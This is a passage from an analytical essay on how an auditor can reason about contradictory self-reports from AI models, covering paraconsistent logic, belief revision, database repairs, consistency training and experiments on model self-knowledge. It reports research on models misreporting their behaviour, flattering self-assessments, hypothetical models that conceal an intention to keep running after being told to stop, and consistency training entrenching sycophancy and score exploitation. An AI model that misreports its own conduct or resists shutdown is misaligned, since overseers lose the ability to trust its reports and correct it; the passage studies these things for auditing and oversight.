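Even dialetheists can accept most of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a good argument that the liar sentence is both true and false does not show that Brisbane both is and is not in Australia. A model's access to a file is much more like Brisbane's location than like the liar sentence.

Contradictions are also useful to questioners. A lawyer cross-examining a witness hopes for two statements that cannot both be true, because they reveal an error or a lie even if the lawyer knows nothing else about the event. An auditor who cannot independently check a model's self-reports is in a similar position.

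Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) used this method on 12 language models in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*. They asked the models to compare the positions of American cities and states two at a time, then looked for loops, such as A west of B, B west of C and C west of A. Such loops can be found without a map. One small model, Llama-3-8B, had an inconsistency score of 82% for east–west comparisons of cities but 26% for north–south ones. The researchers attribute such differences to the models' mistakes with negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°. Someone who had simply accepted that one city was both west and not west of another would have had no reason to look for this weakness.

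A serious objection to using LP for the register is that an auditor who switches to it loses a way to detect contradictions, unless someone builds another. A classical solver can detect when the entries cannot all be true, but LP allows any set of entries to be true together.

### How revision works

The standard theory of belief revision comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and takes the name AGM from their initials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes its three operations:

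- Expansion adds a statement and removes nothing.
- Contraction removes a statement, along with enough others that the rest no longer entail it.
- Revision adds a statement and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

To contract the register by c, the auditor finds the largest subsets that do not entail c, selects the best of them and keeps what those have in common. To revise by "not c", the auditor contracts by c and then adds "not c". Suppose the register contains the first user's answer (c), the answer about stopping and both rules when the second user's answer ("not c") arrives. There is only one such subset, which is everything except c, so the auditor deletes c and adds "not c". The review (r) followed only from c and a rule, so the register no longer entails it.

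This calculation treats the register as a list of entries, called a belief base. The original AGM theory instead represents beliefs as a set that contains everything they entail. The only inconsistent set of that kind is the set of all sentences, so if both answers are included, the auditor can't recover the original sentences from it. With a list of entries, the auditor can still remove the less valuable of the conflicting entries, which is called consolidation.

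AGM revision always accepts the newest statement. If the two users had asked in the opposite order, the same evidence would have left c and the review in the register. A variant called semi-revision accepts a new statement only if it has more "epistemic value" than the statements it contradicts, so it needs a ranking. Gärdenfors proposed giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, and keeping laws of nature over single facts. This might protect the auditor's general rules, but it does not help choose between two short answers from the same model.

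The auditor could instead rank entries by reliability, for example by placing the operating system's log above the model's own reports. That would settle questions about file access, but a more reliable source about a model's intentions is harder to find.

### Choosing which answer to delete

Suppose the auditor also has the rule "if the model cannot read files outside its folder, skip the review". Whether the auditor skips the review then depends on which answer the auditor deletes.

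| Deleted | Review (r) | Skip the review (s) | Alert an operator (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not c" | Yes | No | Yes |
| c | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | No | No | Yes |

The alert follows in every case, but whether the review goes ahead depends entirely on which entry is deleted. Someone who removes c merely because it is the older entry cancels a security review without any evidence that the model lacks access.

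Deleting an answer also discards the auditor's uncertainty about it. Suppose a review takes one hour, and failing to review a model with access would waste a hundred hours on average. The review is then worthwhile if the probability of c is above 1%. An auditor who deletes c because they think it is probably false may therefore make the wrong decision, even if c is false.

### Accepting what every repair supports

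Database researchers developed a way to avoid this choice. *On the Data Complexity of Consistent Query Answering* (2012) notes that cleaning an inconsistent database requires arbitrary choices, because there are usually many ways to do it. In 1999, Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki proposed leaving the database as it is and considering all of its repairs, meaning the consistent databases that differ from it as little as possible. A statement counts as an answer only if it is true in every repair. Their paper *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases* (2002) observes that most of the data in an inconsistent database is probably consistent, so much of it should survive.

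Wijsen's 2019 survey, *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases*, gives the example of a supplier recorded with a status of both 10 and 15, when only one can be right. One repair of the database keeps the 10 and another keeps the 15. In both, the supplier ranks below another supplier whose status is 20, so that conclusion is safe. An auditor could reason the same way if a model told one user that it could open ten outside files and told another that it could open fifteen. If the rules require a review for more than five, a review is required under either repair.

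*A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts* (2025) describes two alternatives. The more cautious one uses only the data that all the repairs share. In the example of ten or fifteen files, the repairs share neither number, so the review would no longer follow. The bolder one accepts whatever holds in at least one repair. In the original register, the repairs correspond to the maximal consistent subsets discussed earlier, and the review follows only under the bolder alternative.

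Preferences can narrow down the repairs. If the model has denied having access 99 times and a system log shows that it has access, the repair that keeps the most entries keeps the denials, while one that gives priority to reliable entries keeps the log. *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts* considers it unrealistic to expect people to enter these priorities by hand for each pair of facts, so it uses general rules.

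Lin and colleagues' results show that removing contradictions from a model's answers can achieve little when the model is a poor source. They removed the conflicts from models' comparisons of American states and drew maps from the results. GPT-4o's map resembled the real one, but the smaller Qwen2-7B's equally consistent map was close to random.

Like classical logic, the database method assumes that at most one status is correct. But Wijsen points out that a useful answer to a query on inconsistent data should rely on a paraconsistent inference relation, because otherwise everything would follow from the data. So people can hold that one of the entries is false and still need paraconsistent reasoning.

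### Reasons for not always restoring consistency

#### The paradox of the preface

In the paradox of the preface, which Priest uses as an example, an author believes every claim in a book but also believes that the book contains an error. The paradox also applies to a large register of self-reports. If each of a thousand reports is 99% likely to be true and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them are true is less than 1 in 20,000. The auditor therefore has good reason to believe each report and also to believe that at least one is false.

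Restoring consistency here does more harm than good. If the auditor adds the entry "at least one of these reports is false" to the thousand reports, removing any one of the 1,001 entries makes the rest consistent. Each report is therefore missing from one of these repairs, and the entries left in that repair imply that the report is false. No report holds in every repair, so the auditor can no longer rely on any of the thousand after admitting that there is probably an error somewhere.

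This is a good argument against demanding consistency from everything a person believes, but it does not favour LP in particular. LP would let the auditor combine the thousand reports into the single claim that all of them are true, which is almost certainly false. Probabilities handle the case better, since each report can be likely while their conjunction is not. The two answers about file access are a different case, because in ordinary probability theory c and "not c" cannot both be more than 50% likely. The preface therefore gives nobody a reason to believe both.

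#### Contradictions that nobody has found

An auditor can remove only the contradictions that someone has found. If the register uses just "and", "or" and "not", a program can find any inconsistency by checking every combination of truth values, though each further simple statement doubles the number of combinations. Once the entries include general claims about "all" or "some" things, no program can decide in every case whether they are consistent. A program that searches all possible proofs will eventually find any contradiction, but if it has found none so far, the auditor may not know whether one exists. Repairs can be hard to calculate too. Finding the smallest number of comparisons to remove from Lin and colleagues' loops is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case.

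The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a paraconsistent logic is desirable even for people who remove every contradiction they find, because hidden ones could otherwise produce spurious answers. This argument is persuasive for a large register that combines reports and rules from many sources. However, it supports guarding against unknown contradictions, not keeping a known one.

#### Decisions that cannot wait

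Resolving a conflict takes time. An operator may need to know tonight whether the register supports the alert, even if a test of the model's file access won't finish until tomorrow. The theory of belief revision allows for this interval. An auditor can revise a belief base by first removing the old statement, and so temporarily believe neither answer, or by first adding the new one, and so temporarily believe both. The second procedure, called external revision, passes through an inconsistent state, and anyone who applied classical logic to the register then could derive any statement.

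A classical auditor can avoid this by setting both answers aside until the test is finished, and the alert still follows from the other entries. This is a good policy for a conflict someone has already found, but it also sets aside the only report that calls for a review, so a review would again require a separate rule about conflicting answers.

### Investigating a contradiction while tolerating it

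A company can use different tools to decide what follows from the register and to decide what to investigate. One program could search for conflicts, which *Using ASP(Q) to Handle Inconsistent Prioritized Data* (2026) defines as the smallest sets of entries that are inconsistent with the rules. It would send each conflict to a person to investigate. A second program, using a logic without explosion, could answer urgent questions in the meantime.

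The search program could use classical logic. It should also start the investigation directly instead of relying on the register to derive "investigate" from an if-then rule, since modus ponens is not valid in LP. The record that two answers conflict is itself consistent, so it can stay in the log after the auditor deletes the wrong answer.

Explosion is also not a particularly good way to detect inconsistency, because a solver may give no warning when it "proves" something from inconsistent premises, as in the *Sequent-Prover* example. A list of conflicts is more helpful because it shows which entries to examine.

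A company that tolerates contradictions in its register may leave them unresolved, because a list of conflicts is easy to ignore, whereas someone has to deal with a contradiction that stops a program from working. The company would need to make someone responsible for resolving each contradiction by a deadline. Classical logic would not solve this management problem either if engineers got into the habit of deleting whichever entry was blocking the program.

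### Training models to answer consistently

Developers can also try to prevent contradictions by training models to give both users the same answer. According to *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), consistency training encourages a model to respond in the same way to versions of a prompt that differ only in, for example, framing or style. It does not directly teach a new target behaviour.

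In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for using the method much more widely. Developers usually score each answer separately, but a contradiction is visible only when someone compares two. They propose scoring a group of answers 0 if they are consistent and −1 if not, and training the model to raise its average score alongside its usual objectives. Judging whether two answers agree is often easier than producing the right answer, so the method needs little human labelling. They warn that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming uselessly cautious, and do not think models should be perfectly consistent.

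Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, applied this idea to models' reports about themselves. They rewarded agreement between a model's description of its behaviour and its actual behaviour in response to a separate prompt. They could adjust the description to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the description, or both.

In the first experiment, a model learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. For 50 coins it saw both sample flips and the probability, and for the other 50 it saw only flips. Consistency training then used 40 of the flips-only coins, rewarding the model for stating probabilities that matched its own flips. On the ten coins held out for testing, the R² between the stated probabilities and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. The R² between the stated and true probabilities reached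 0.63, close to the 0.69 of a model that had learned the true probabilities for all the other coins.

The second experiment concerned refusals, mainly by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model described how it handled various kinds of request, and another model used each description to write requests that the first would refuse if the description was accurate. At first, the model refused 36% of them. After the researchers trained it to give descriptions that fit its behaviour, it refused 92%.

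Training the behaviour to fit the descriptions mainly made the model safer. The success rate of attacks in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 15% to 0.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. The descriptions also became a better guide to what the model would refuse, but the improvement was smaller than before. On the test with requests that should lead to a refusal, the model refused 62%, up from 36%.

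### Truer reports or only more uniform ones

The two experiments are encouraging because the researchers compared the model's reports with something other than more reports. Training a model only to make its answers agree with each other doesn't include this check. Suppose a model that can read outside files denies it in 70% of conversations. Two independent answers will then conflict 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), which gives an auditor a good chance of noticing the problem. If training makes the model always give the more common answer, the conflicts disappear and every answer is wrong.

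Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found a similar danger in practice. They trained open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied one of seven consistency methods. Across 602 runs, the results depended on the kind of misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour | Share of runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow harmful examples | 72% |
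| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | 50% |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy) | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to suppress behaviour that varies between prompts and reinforce behaviour that is already stable, and they note that "consistency is not the same as correctness". Consistency training increased sycophancy by about 20 percentage points on average in the base versions of Llama 3.1, but the increase was close to zero in the versions already trained to follow instructions, so a deployed assistant may be less vulnerable. Africa and Mani did not test models that deceive their developers, but they expect deception to be a coherent behaviour, like sycophancy. If so, consistency training might make a model's false reports about its intentions more stable.

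A model can also become more consistent by ignoring useful information. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used four methods to train two small models to give the same answer whether or not the user suggested one. Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. A model trained this way might disregard a user who correctly tells it that an administrator has just widened its permissions.

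Researchers can instead reward accuracy directly when they can measure the behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a simple arithmetic problem. After the researchers added a misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten, though both had predicted that their answer would not change. The researchers then trained three smaller models on questions of this kind, checking each prediction against the model's actual behaviour, and all three improved overall.

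The improvement does not seem to depend on privileged access to a model's own workings, since a trained Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model itself. This may not matter to an auditor, as long as the reports are accurate. A bigger difficulty is that training can change what the reports describe. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned to make some narrow predictions, but their behaviour also changed, and the gains did not transfer broadly.

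This difficulty is small for file access, because the operating system's permissions stay the same whatever the model learns to report. It is much greater for intentions, and training can use only behaviour that occurs while researchers are watching. If a model told to stop continues in only one of ten thousand trials, the training will probably never include an example, and the model may go on consistently reporting that it always stops.

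## What experiments show about why models contradict themselves

Training a model to report consistently that it always stops is useful only if those reports have some connection with what it does. Similarly, an auditor who keeps both answers about file access, assigns them to separate contexts or deletes one relies on at least one of them for information about the model's access. Experiments on language models suggest that sometimes neither answer provides any. These experiments mostly concern consciousness, moods, moral judgements and general tendencies, not file permissions or orders to stop, so applying them to the register involves some extrapolation.

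### Misreading "yes" and "no"

A log can contain contradictions that the model never produced. Suppose a user asks, "Do you not have access to files outside your folder?" and the model answers "yes". This may mean that it does have access, or that the user is right and it does not. A program that logs only the first word can't distinguish the two meanings, so it may record the wrong one.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) measured how often guesses about a reply's meaning based on its first word are wrong. The researchers collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages to questions about short moral stories. In one part of the study, the replies had to begin with "yes" or "no". A fixed rule interpreted the first word, counting "yes" as support for whatever term the question contained, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged what the whole sentence asserted. The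 two readings conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and in 31.3% of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The researchers then rechecked the conflicts with judge models that reasoned for longer. These models agreed with Sonnet's reading in at least 93% of the negative cases but only about half of the plain ones, so the true rate for plain questions is probably below 3.3%.

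The judgements in the full sentences hardly depended on the form of the question, but the meaning of "yes" varied, even within one language. In English, "yes" after "Don't you think ...?" supported the term in the question 99% of the time, but after "Do you not agree ...?" or "Do you not oppose ...?" it did so only 22% of the time. For one Japanese question, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 mostly followed one convention and Claude Haiku 4.5 the other, although the same company makes all three. An auditor can avoid most of these false contradictions by logging the question and the complete reply.

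Plain questions have a different problem, because models tend to answer "no" to them. Huang and colleagues found this tendency in all 48 combinations of model and language. On average, replies supported a given judgement about 22 percentage points less often when that required a "yes" than when it required a "no". A model with this tendency might answer "no" both to "Can you read files outside your folder?" and to "Are you confined to your folder?" The register would then contain a contradiction caused by the tendency, not by anything about the files.

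Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five older models the same questions about legal texts in several forms, including "Do you agree that ...?" and "Do you disagree that ...?" Of the 3,394 questions in English, Llama-3.3-70B answered "yes" to 1,289 in the "agree" form and 3,125 in the "disagree" form. These add up to 1,020 more than the number of questions, so the model must have said that it both agreed and disagreed on at least 30% of them. The same calculation gives minimums of 20% to 28% for three of the other models, but GPT-4o's totals do not imply that it ever answered "yes" to both forms.

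Braun concludes that in English the models are biased towards the word "no", whatever it means. The "disagree" questions don't fit this conclusion well. Answering "no" to them means accepting the proposed classification, and all five models accepted it less often than when the question offered two options. A tendency to reject whatever the question proposes would explain the English results better. In German and Polish, the wording also changed the answers, but without a clear pattern.

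Translating longer answers into logical formulas can create further contradictions. For *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open-weight models about moral dilemmas, varying the argument in the prompt, and compared the answers in pairs. The highest contradiction rate they report, 78%, comes from seven of nine pairs in one scenario, about lying to a dying mother with dementia. Across all scenarios, their tables show contradictions in 19 of 108 pairs, or 18%.

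Not all of these are contradictions in the strict sense. In a worked example, one prompt described the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, and another described telling the truth as rigid adherence to a rule at the expense of a vulnerable person. Llama-3.1-8B answered one prompt by saying that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and the other by saying that it depends on weighing honesty against the mother's need for protection. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as an inconsistency because the two standards differ, but neither answer denies the other. An auditor who turns conversations into register entries could easily make the same mistake.

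### How training can produce both answers

Other contradictions are really in the model's output. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Kristina Šekrst of the University of Zagreb traced one back through the training of the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose developers have published its intermediate versions and much of its training data. When Šekrst asked the finished model "Are you conscious?", the answer was no in 23 of 25 samples. When she told it to ignore its guidelines about discussing its own consciousness and answer plainly, the answer was yes in 19 of 25. Even asking for a one-word answer without hedging, which favors neither answer, raised the number of claims to be conscious from two to nine.

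Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of example dialogues. In preference training, it learns to produce the kind of answer that people or another model prefer when comparing two. The table shows how OLMo 2's behaviour changed.

| Measure | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
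|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "feelings" as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have" | 0.1% | 24.6% | 23.1% | 21.3% |
| Claims an inner life when asked plainly | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Denies an inner life after the prompt says it has none | 53.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

The probabilities in the first row are relative to five other words, such as "access". The other rows combine ten questions about feelings, pain, preferences and similar subjects.

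Four trillion tokens of pretraining left the model's probability of "feelings" close to zero, and fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens of dialogue multiplied it by roughly 200. Šekrst had expected the model to pick up its denials from web pages that quote chatbots, but the phrase "as an AI language model" appeared 2,664 times per billion tokens in the dialogues, compared with 0.28 times in a collection of web text similar to the pretraining data.

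Preference training then halved the rate at which the model claimed an inner life when asked plainly. However, when the model was told to ignore its guidelines, the later stages of training raised the number of such claims from three in 25 after fine-tuning to 19 in the finished model. These samples are small, but the increase is too large to put down to chance.

The format mattered as much as the wording. Chat software surrounds each message with a template, a set of usually hidden markers that show whose turn it is. Šekrst also tested the finished model without the template. When told in the prompt that it had no inner life, the model denied having one in 49% of cases, down from 92% with the template. When asked plain questions, it claimed to have one in 32% of answers, up from 8%. Both new rates are close to those from before fine-tuning. Chat models rarely receive text without a template,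 so this test may exaggerate the template's role. But it suggests that two users who reach the same model through different software could get conflicting answers to the same question.

This is unusually direct evidence about where a contradiction came from, but OLMo 2 is tiny by current standards and received far less training in how to answer than today's leading assistants. Šekrst cites work by Skylar DeTure that found trained denials in 115 models from more than 25 providers, so at least the denials are not limited to small models. The subject matter is a more serious limitation, because nobody can independently check whether a model is conscious, whereas anyone with the right permissions can check whether it can open a file.

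### When a self-report counts as testimony

People learn most of what they know from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. Šekrst takes two conditions from the philosophy of testimony and self-reference and applies them to language models.

The reference condition requires the word "I" in a report to refer to the system that produced it. Someone may know that the shopper with the torn sack of sugar is making a mess without realising that they are that shopper. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 2 seldom described itself as an AI, and 74% of the times it did, it was continuing a story about a chatbot, so "I" referred to a character. Šekrst does not claim that the condition fails for the finished model, because "I" in a chat assistant's reply may well refer to the deployed system.

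The causation condition requires the reported state to play some part in producing the report. When someone says it is raining, listeners learn about the weather only because the weather is part of why the person said so. They learn nothing about today's weather from a recording of the same sentence, even if it is raining. The natural test is whether the report would have changed if the state had changed and the question had stayed the same.

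Preference training gives no reason to think that reports of consciousness pass this test. The people who choose between two answers cannot see whether the model is conscious, so they would have encouraged the same denials either way. Šekrst concludes that the causation condition is "not met", which is weaker than saying that it is false. Even a complete history of the model's wording would leave open whether some internal state also contributes. People also learn from others how to talk about feelings, but there is independent evidence that their reports depend on their states, such as the way reports of pain change with the strength of the stimulus.

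A machine could meet this condition. Šekrst describes experiments in which Jack Lindsey inserted the internal representation of a known concept into a model's processing and asked whether the model noticed anything. Claude Opus models noticed it about 20% of the time under favourable conditions, with almost no false alarms. Their detection was unreliable, but when they succeeded, an identified internal state caused the report.

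Šekrst applies the conditions equally to both answers. The assertion of consciousness followed an instruction to ignore guidelines, but the denial also depended on a frame, the ordinary chat format in which the developers had trained the model. The denial is not better evidence just because it is the model's usual answer, so that alone is no reason to keep it and delete the assertion.

An auditor can directly test whether reports about file access meet the causation condition by switching the model's access on and off and asking the same question each time. If the answers are the same in both settings, they carry no information about access. The reports could easily pass the test if the model can see its current permissions or try to open a file before answering. The auditor can't run the same test on reports about intentions, because there is no comparable way to switch an intention on and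 off.

### When neither answer is evidence

The strength of an answer as evidence for or against a claim depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that answer if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

Suppose that OLMo 2's training and the framing of the prompt completely determine how likely each answer about consciousness is. Then, whether or not the model is conscious, it denies being conscious 92% of the time when asked plainly and asserts it 76% of the time when told to ignore its guidelines. If the samples are independent, the probability of a denial followed by an assertion is 0.92 × 0.76, or about 0.70, in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that the model was conscious should still think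 so after each answer, and after both. The two answers also don't support the idea that the model both is and is not conscious, because training and framing already make the contradiction likely.

This is a problem for treating conflicting answers as conflicting evidence, as in Carnielli and Rodrigues's logic. If each answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, there is no evidence on either side. Belnap's value "both" would still describe the log correctly, but the evidence should get the value "neither", which LP lacks.

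When a model's answers depend on the facts, two conflicting answers may not cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models are asked whether they can read outside files, and that 90% of answers from models with access are "yes", compared with 30% from models without it. A "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3, or 3, and a "no" has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.7, or 1/7. If the two answers are independent, their combined ratio is 3/7, so an auditor who initially put the probability of access at 50% should lower it to 30%. The "no" is more informative here because models with access rarely give it.

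To use such a calculation, the auditor needs to know how often models with and without access give each answer in each frame. The auditor cannot get these rates from a collection of answers, however large, and has to test models whose access is already known.

### Questions that change what they ask about

Two conflicting reports may both be accurate if the state changed between them. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 a task that was secretly impossible. The system rejected whatever data a model submitted, each time for a new reason. With every action, the model had to describe its state and rate its strain from 1 to 7.

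The models could also use a tool that supposedly cleared their internal buffers and restored their processing to a neutral state, but it only returned a message saying that the reset was complete. After using it, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from "stuck", with a rating of 6, to "ready to continue", with a rating of 4, although it was no closer to finishing. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect in all four models, which suggests that the ratings were not just falling naturally from a peak.

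Most of the effect came from the tool's description rather than the message it returned. Szeider then told the models that words such as "baseline" were cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress on the task. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used the tool, while Claude stopped using it. GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a clear result.

Szeider offers two explanations. The models may have produced reports that fitted the description without any change in an underlying state. Or the description may have changed something in their processing, much as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain, and the reports may have accurately reflected that change. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the ratings were useless as a guide to progress on the task.

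*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared models' ratings of their own states with measurements of their internal activity. The study covered eight open-weight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, in 800 conversations. For each of four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity), Martorell and Bianchi built a probe, which estimates from a model's internal activity how strongly the state is present. They took one probe reading before asking the model to rate the state from 0 to 9, and another as its answer began.

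The ratings matched the second reading much better. Where there was a clear positive relationship, the probe reading taken after the question explained 13.6% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 2.0% for the reading taken before it. Asking the question also changed the reading by about three standard deviations compared with an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous reply changed it by as much, so the effect was not specific to questions about feelings.

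The second reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so it may partly detect the number the model is about to give. Martorell and Bianchi therefore also changed the internal activity along each probe's direction while keeping the conversation fixed. The rating moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. This is some evidence that the ratings meet the causation condition, and stronger evidence than a correlation. But in the two models where they also tried 20 random directions, only four of the eight probes had a larger effect than all of the random ones. A rating also matched the probe for its own state better than it matched the other three probes in only nine of the 32 combinations. A model's rating of its happiness may therefore depend on something internal without measuring happiness.

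These two studies give the separate-contexts view its best experimental support. If each question partly creates the state that the model then reports, reports from two conversations may describe different states and so not contradict each other. This cannot explain the two answers about file access, because asking about permissions does not change them. It might apply to intentions, because asking a model whether it will stop could affect what it does when told to stop. Its answer would then not reliably predict what it would do in a conversation where nobody had asked.

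### Descriptions of AI assistants in general

A model may also contradict itself because it has little information about its own behaviour and answers from a general picture of AI assistants. The detailed results from Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations bear on this and cover twelve model entries, counting three frontier models twice because the researchers ran each with and without reasoning. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected, then asked the model to predict those rates. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

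| Basis for the prediction | Average of all evaluations | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Model's report about itself, with its past results | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Model's report about itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Same items, but about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Average of other models' reports about themselves, with the exact items | 0.35 | 0.62 |
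| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 | 0.83 |

If the models had special knowledge of themselves, they should have done clearly better on questions about "you", but the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small and could be chance. The frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not clearly better than the smaller ones at describing themselves, although the results were too uncertain to rule out a modest improvement.

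In the capability evaluation, models predicted how well they would do in different academic subjects. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in the results was specific to a particular model, since the same subjects tended to be hard for all the models. A model could therefore make reasonable predictions from general knowledge, without any information about itself. General knowledge would not be enough for questions about file access, because some assistants can read a user's other files and some cannot. A model relying on it could plausibly give either answer, and a small change in wording might decide which. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, but it fits the correlations.

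The models' self-reports were also flattering. In the six evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the capability evaluation, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. On PropensityBench, a test of dangerous behaviour, models gave uniform denials when asked about any named model, but their answers about AI agents in general varied with the situation. An auditor who asks both ways may therefore get "I would never do that" and "AI agents sometimes do that" from the same model. If the model is a typical agent, the less flattering answer probably predicts its behaviour better.

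### Deliberate misreporting

Models may also contradict themselves because they mislead some of the people who ask. In deliberate misreporting, unlike in error, the model has the relevant information but gives a contrary answer because that serves some aim, such as avoiding a shutdown or getting a good score. Contradictions could arise if a model told its developers one thing and other users another, or if it usually concealed something but occasionally revealed it by accident.

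The flattering bias could be a mild case of this, or a habit from training, like OLMo 2's denials. Blandfort and Pawar tried a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which respondents say how many statements on a list apply to them without saying which. It revealed no hidden knowledge where direct questions had failed. This counts against simple concealment, but Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their experiments cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

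Evidence from inside models is also ambiguous. Šekrst discusses experiments by Cameron Berg and colleagues, who found internal features associated with deception and role-play and changed their strength. Suppressing these features made models claim subjective experience almost every time, and strengthening them brought back the usual denials. One interpretation is that the denials are a kind of pretence. Šekrst thinks it more likely that models claiming experience were imitating how people describe themselves in the training text, which would not involve the deception features. The experiment shows that the reports depend on these features, but it doesn't establish whether they depend on experience.

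Asking a model about its own honesty does not help much. In Blandfort and Pawar's evaluation of lying under pressure, models' self-reports had a correlation of only 0.08 with how often they lied in different situations, compared with 0.73 for the average behaviour of other models. In their evaluation of agents acting against their operators' interests, observing a model in similar invented scenarios gave a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.19 for asking it. Observation was less successful overall, with an average correlation of 0.14 across all their evaluations. Still, for an entry such as i, the report that the model means to continue after an order to stop, test trials are probably a better source than further questions.

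A competent deceiver would try not to contradict itself, so consistent answers are not reassuring. If a model would deny intending to continue whether or not it did, its denials have a likelihood ratio of 1 and provide no evidence about its intention, however often it repeats them.

An admission may be much stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose a model that intends to continue admits it in 2% of conversations, and a model without that intention falsely claims it in 0.1%. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 20, while a denial has a ratio of 0.98 / 0.999, or almost 1. If the model makes one admission and one denial, and the two are independent, the combined ratio is still almost 20. An auditor who initially gave the intention a probability of 1% should raise it to about 17%, and should not dismiss the admission merely because the model has since denied it.

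The size of this effect depends on the frame. If the admission came after a user had told the model to ignore its guidelines or play a rogue AI, a harmless model might have been just as likely to make it, and the ratio could again be close to 1. The auditor can estimate how often harmless models make such admissions by giving the same prompt to models with no sign of the intention. Estimating how often models with the intention would admit it is much harder, because that requires models already known to have it.

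## Whether safety rules still work once a contradiction is tolerated

A model's admission that it intends to continue after an order to stop is useful only if someone acts on it. The auditor's rule "not i or a" is meant to produce an alert, a, from the report i. In LP, a does not follow, even though no other entry denies i, because LP always allows i to be a glut, meaning both true and false. Beall's *Free of detachment* (2013) describes a similar, longstanding objection that theories with gluts give up modus ponens for the material conditional, which ordinary theoretical work depends on. A theorist may be able to reach the same conclusion by another argument, but if the auditor's alert is not sent, nobody is protected. Logicians have proposed several ways to recover the alert without letting a contradiction imply everything.

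### Assuming as few gluts as possible

Priest (1991), in *Minimally inconsistent LP*, proposed treating consistency as a default assumption. The resulting logic uses LP's interpretations but ignores those that are more inconsistent than the premises require. For the register, the candidates are the interpretations in which all the entries hold, and they are compared by which simple statements they make gluts. A candidate is minimally inconsistent if no other candidate avoids some of its gluts without adding new ones. A conclusion follows if it holds in every minimally inconsistent interpretation.

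One interpretation is better than another only if its gluts are a proper subset of the other's. An interpretation whose only glut is c is therefore neither better nor worse than one whose only gluts are i and r, even though it has fewer gluts.

Of the 45 interpretations in which all the register's entries hold, four make c the only glut:

| c | i | a | r | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
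| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The other 41 are excluded because they have gluts besides c. The alert (a) holds in all four rows, so it follows. The review (r) and the flood (h) each fail in two, so neither follows.

This logic is a large improvement on LP. When the entries are consistent, the shortest list is empty and the logic agrees with classical logic, so an auditor who adopts it as a precaution loses no classical inferences before a contradiction appears. A contradiction about file access also does not affect the alert, as it did under Jennings and Schotch's forcing.

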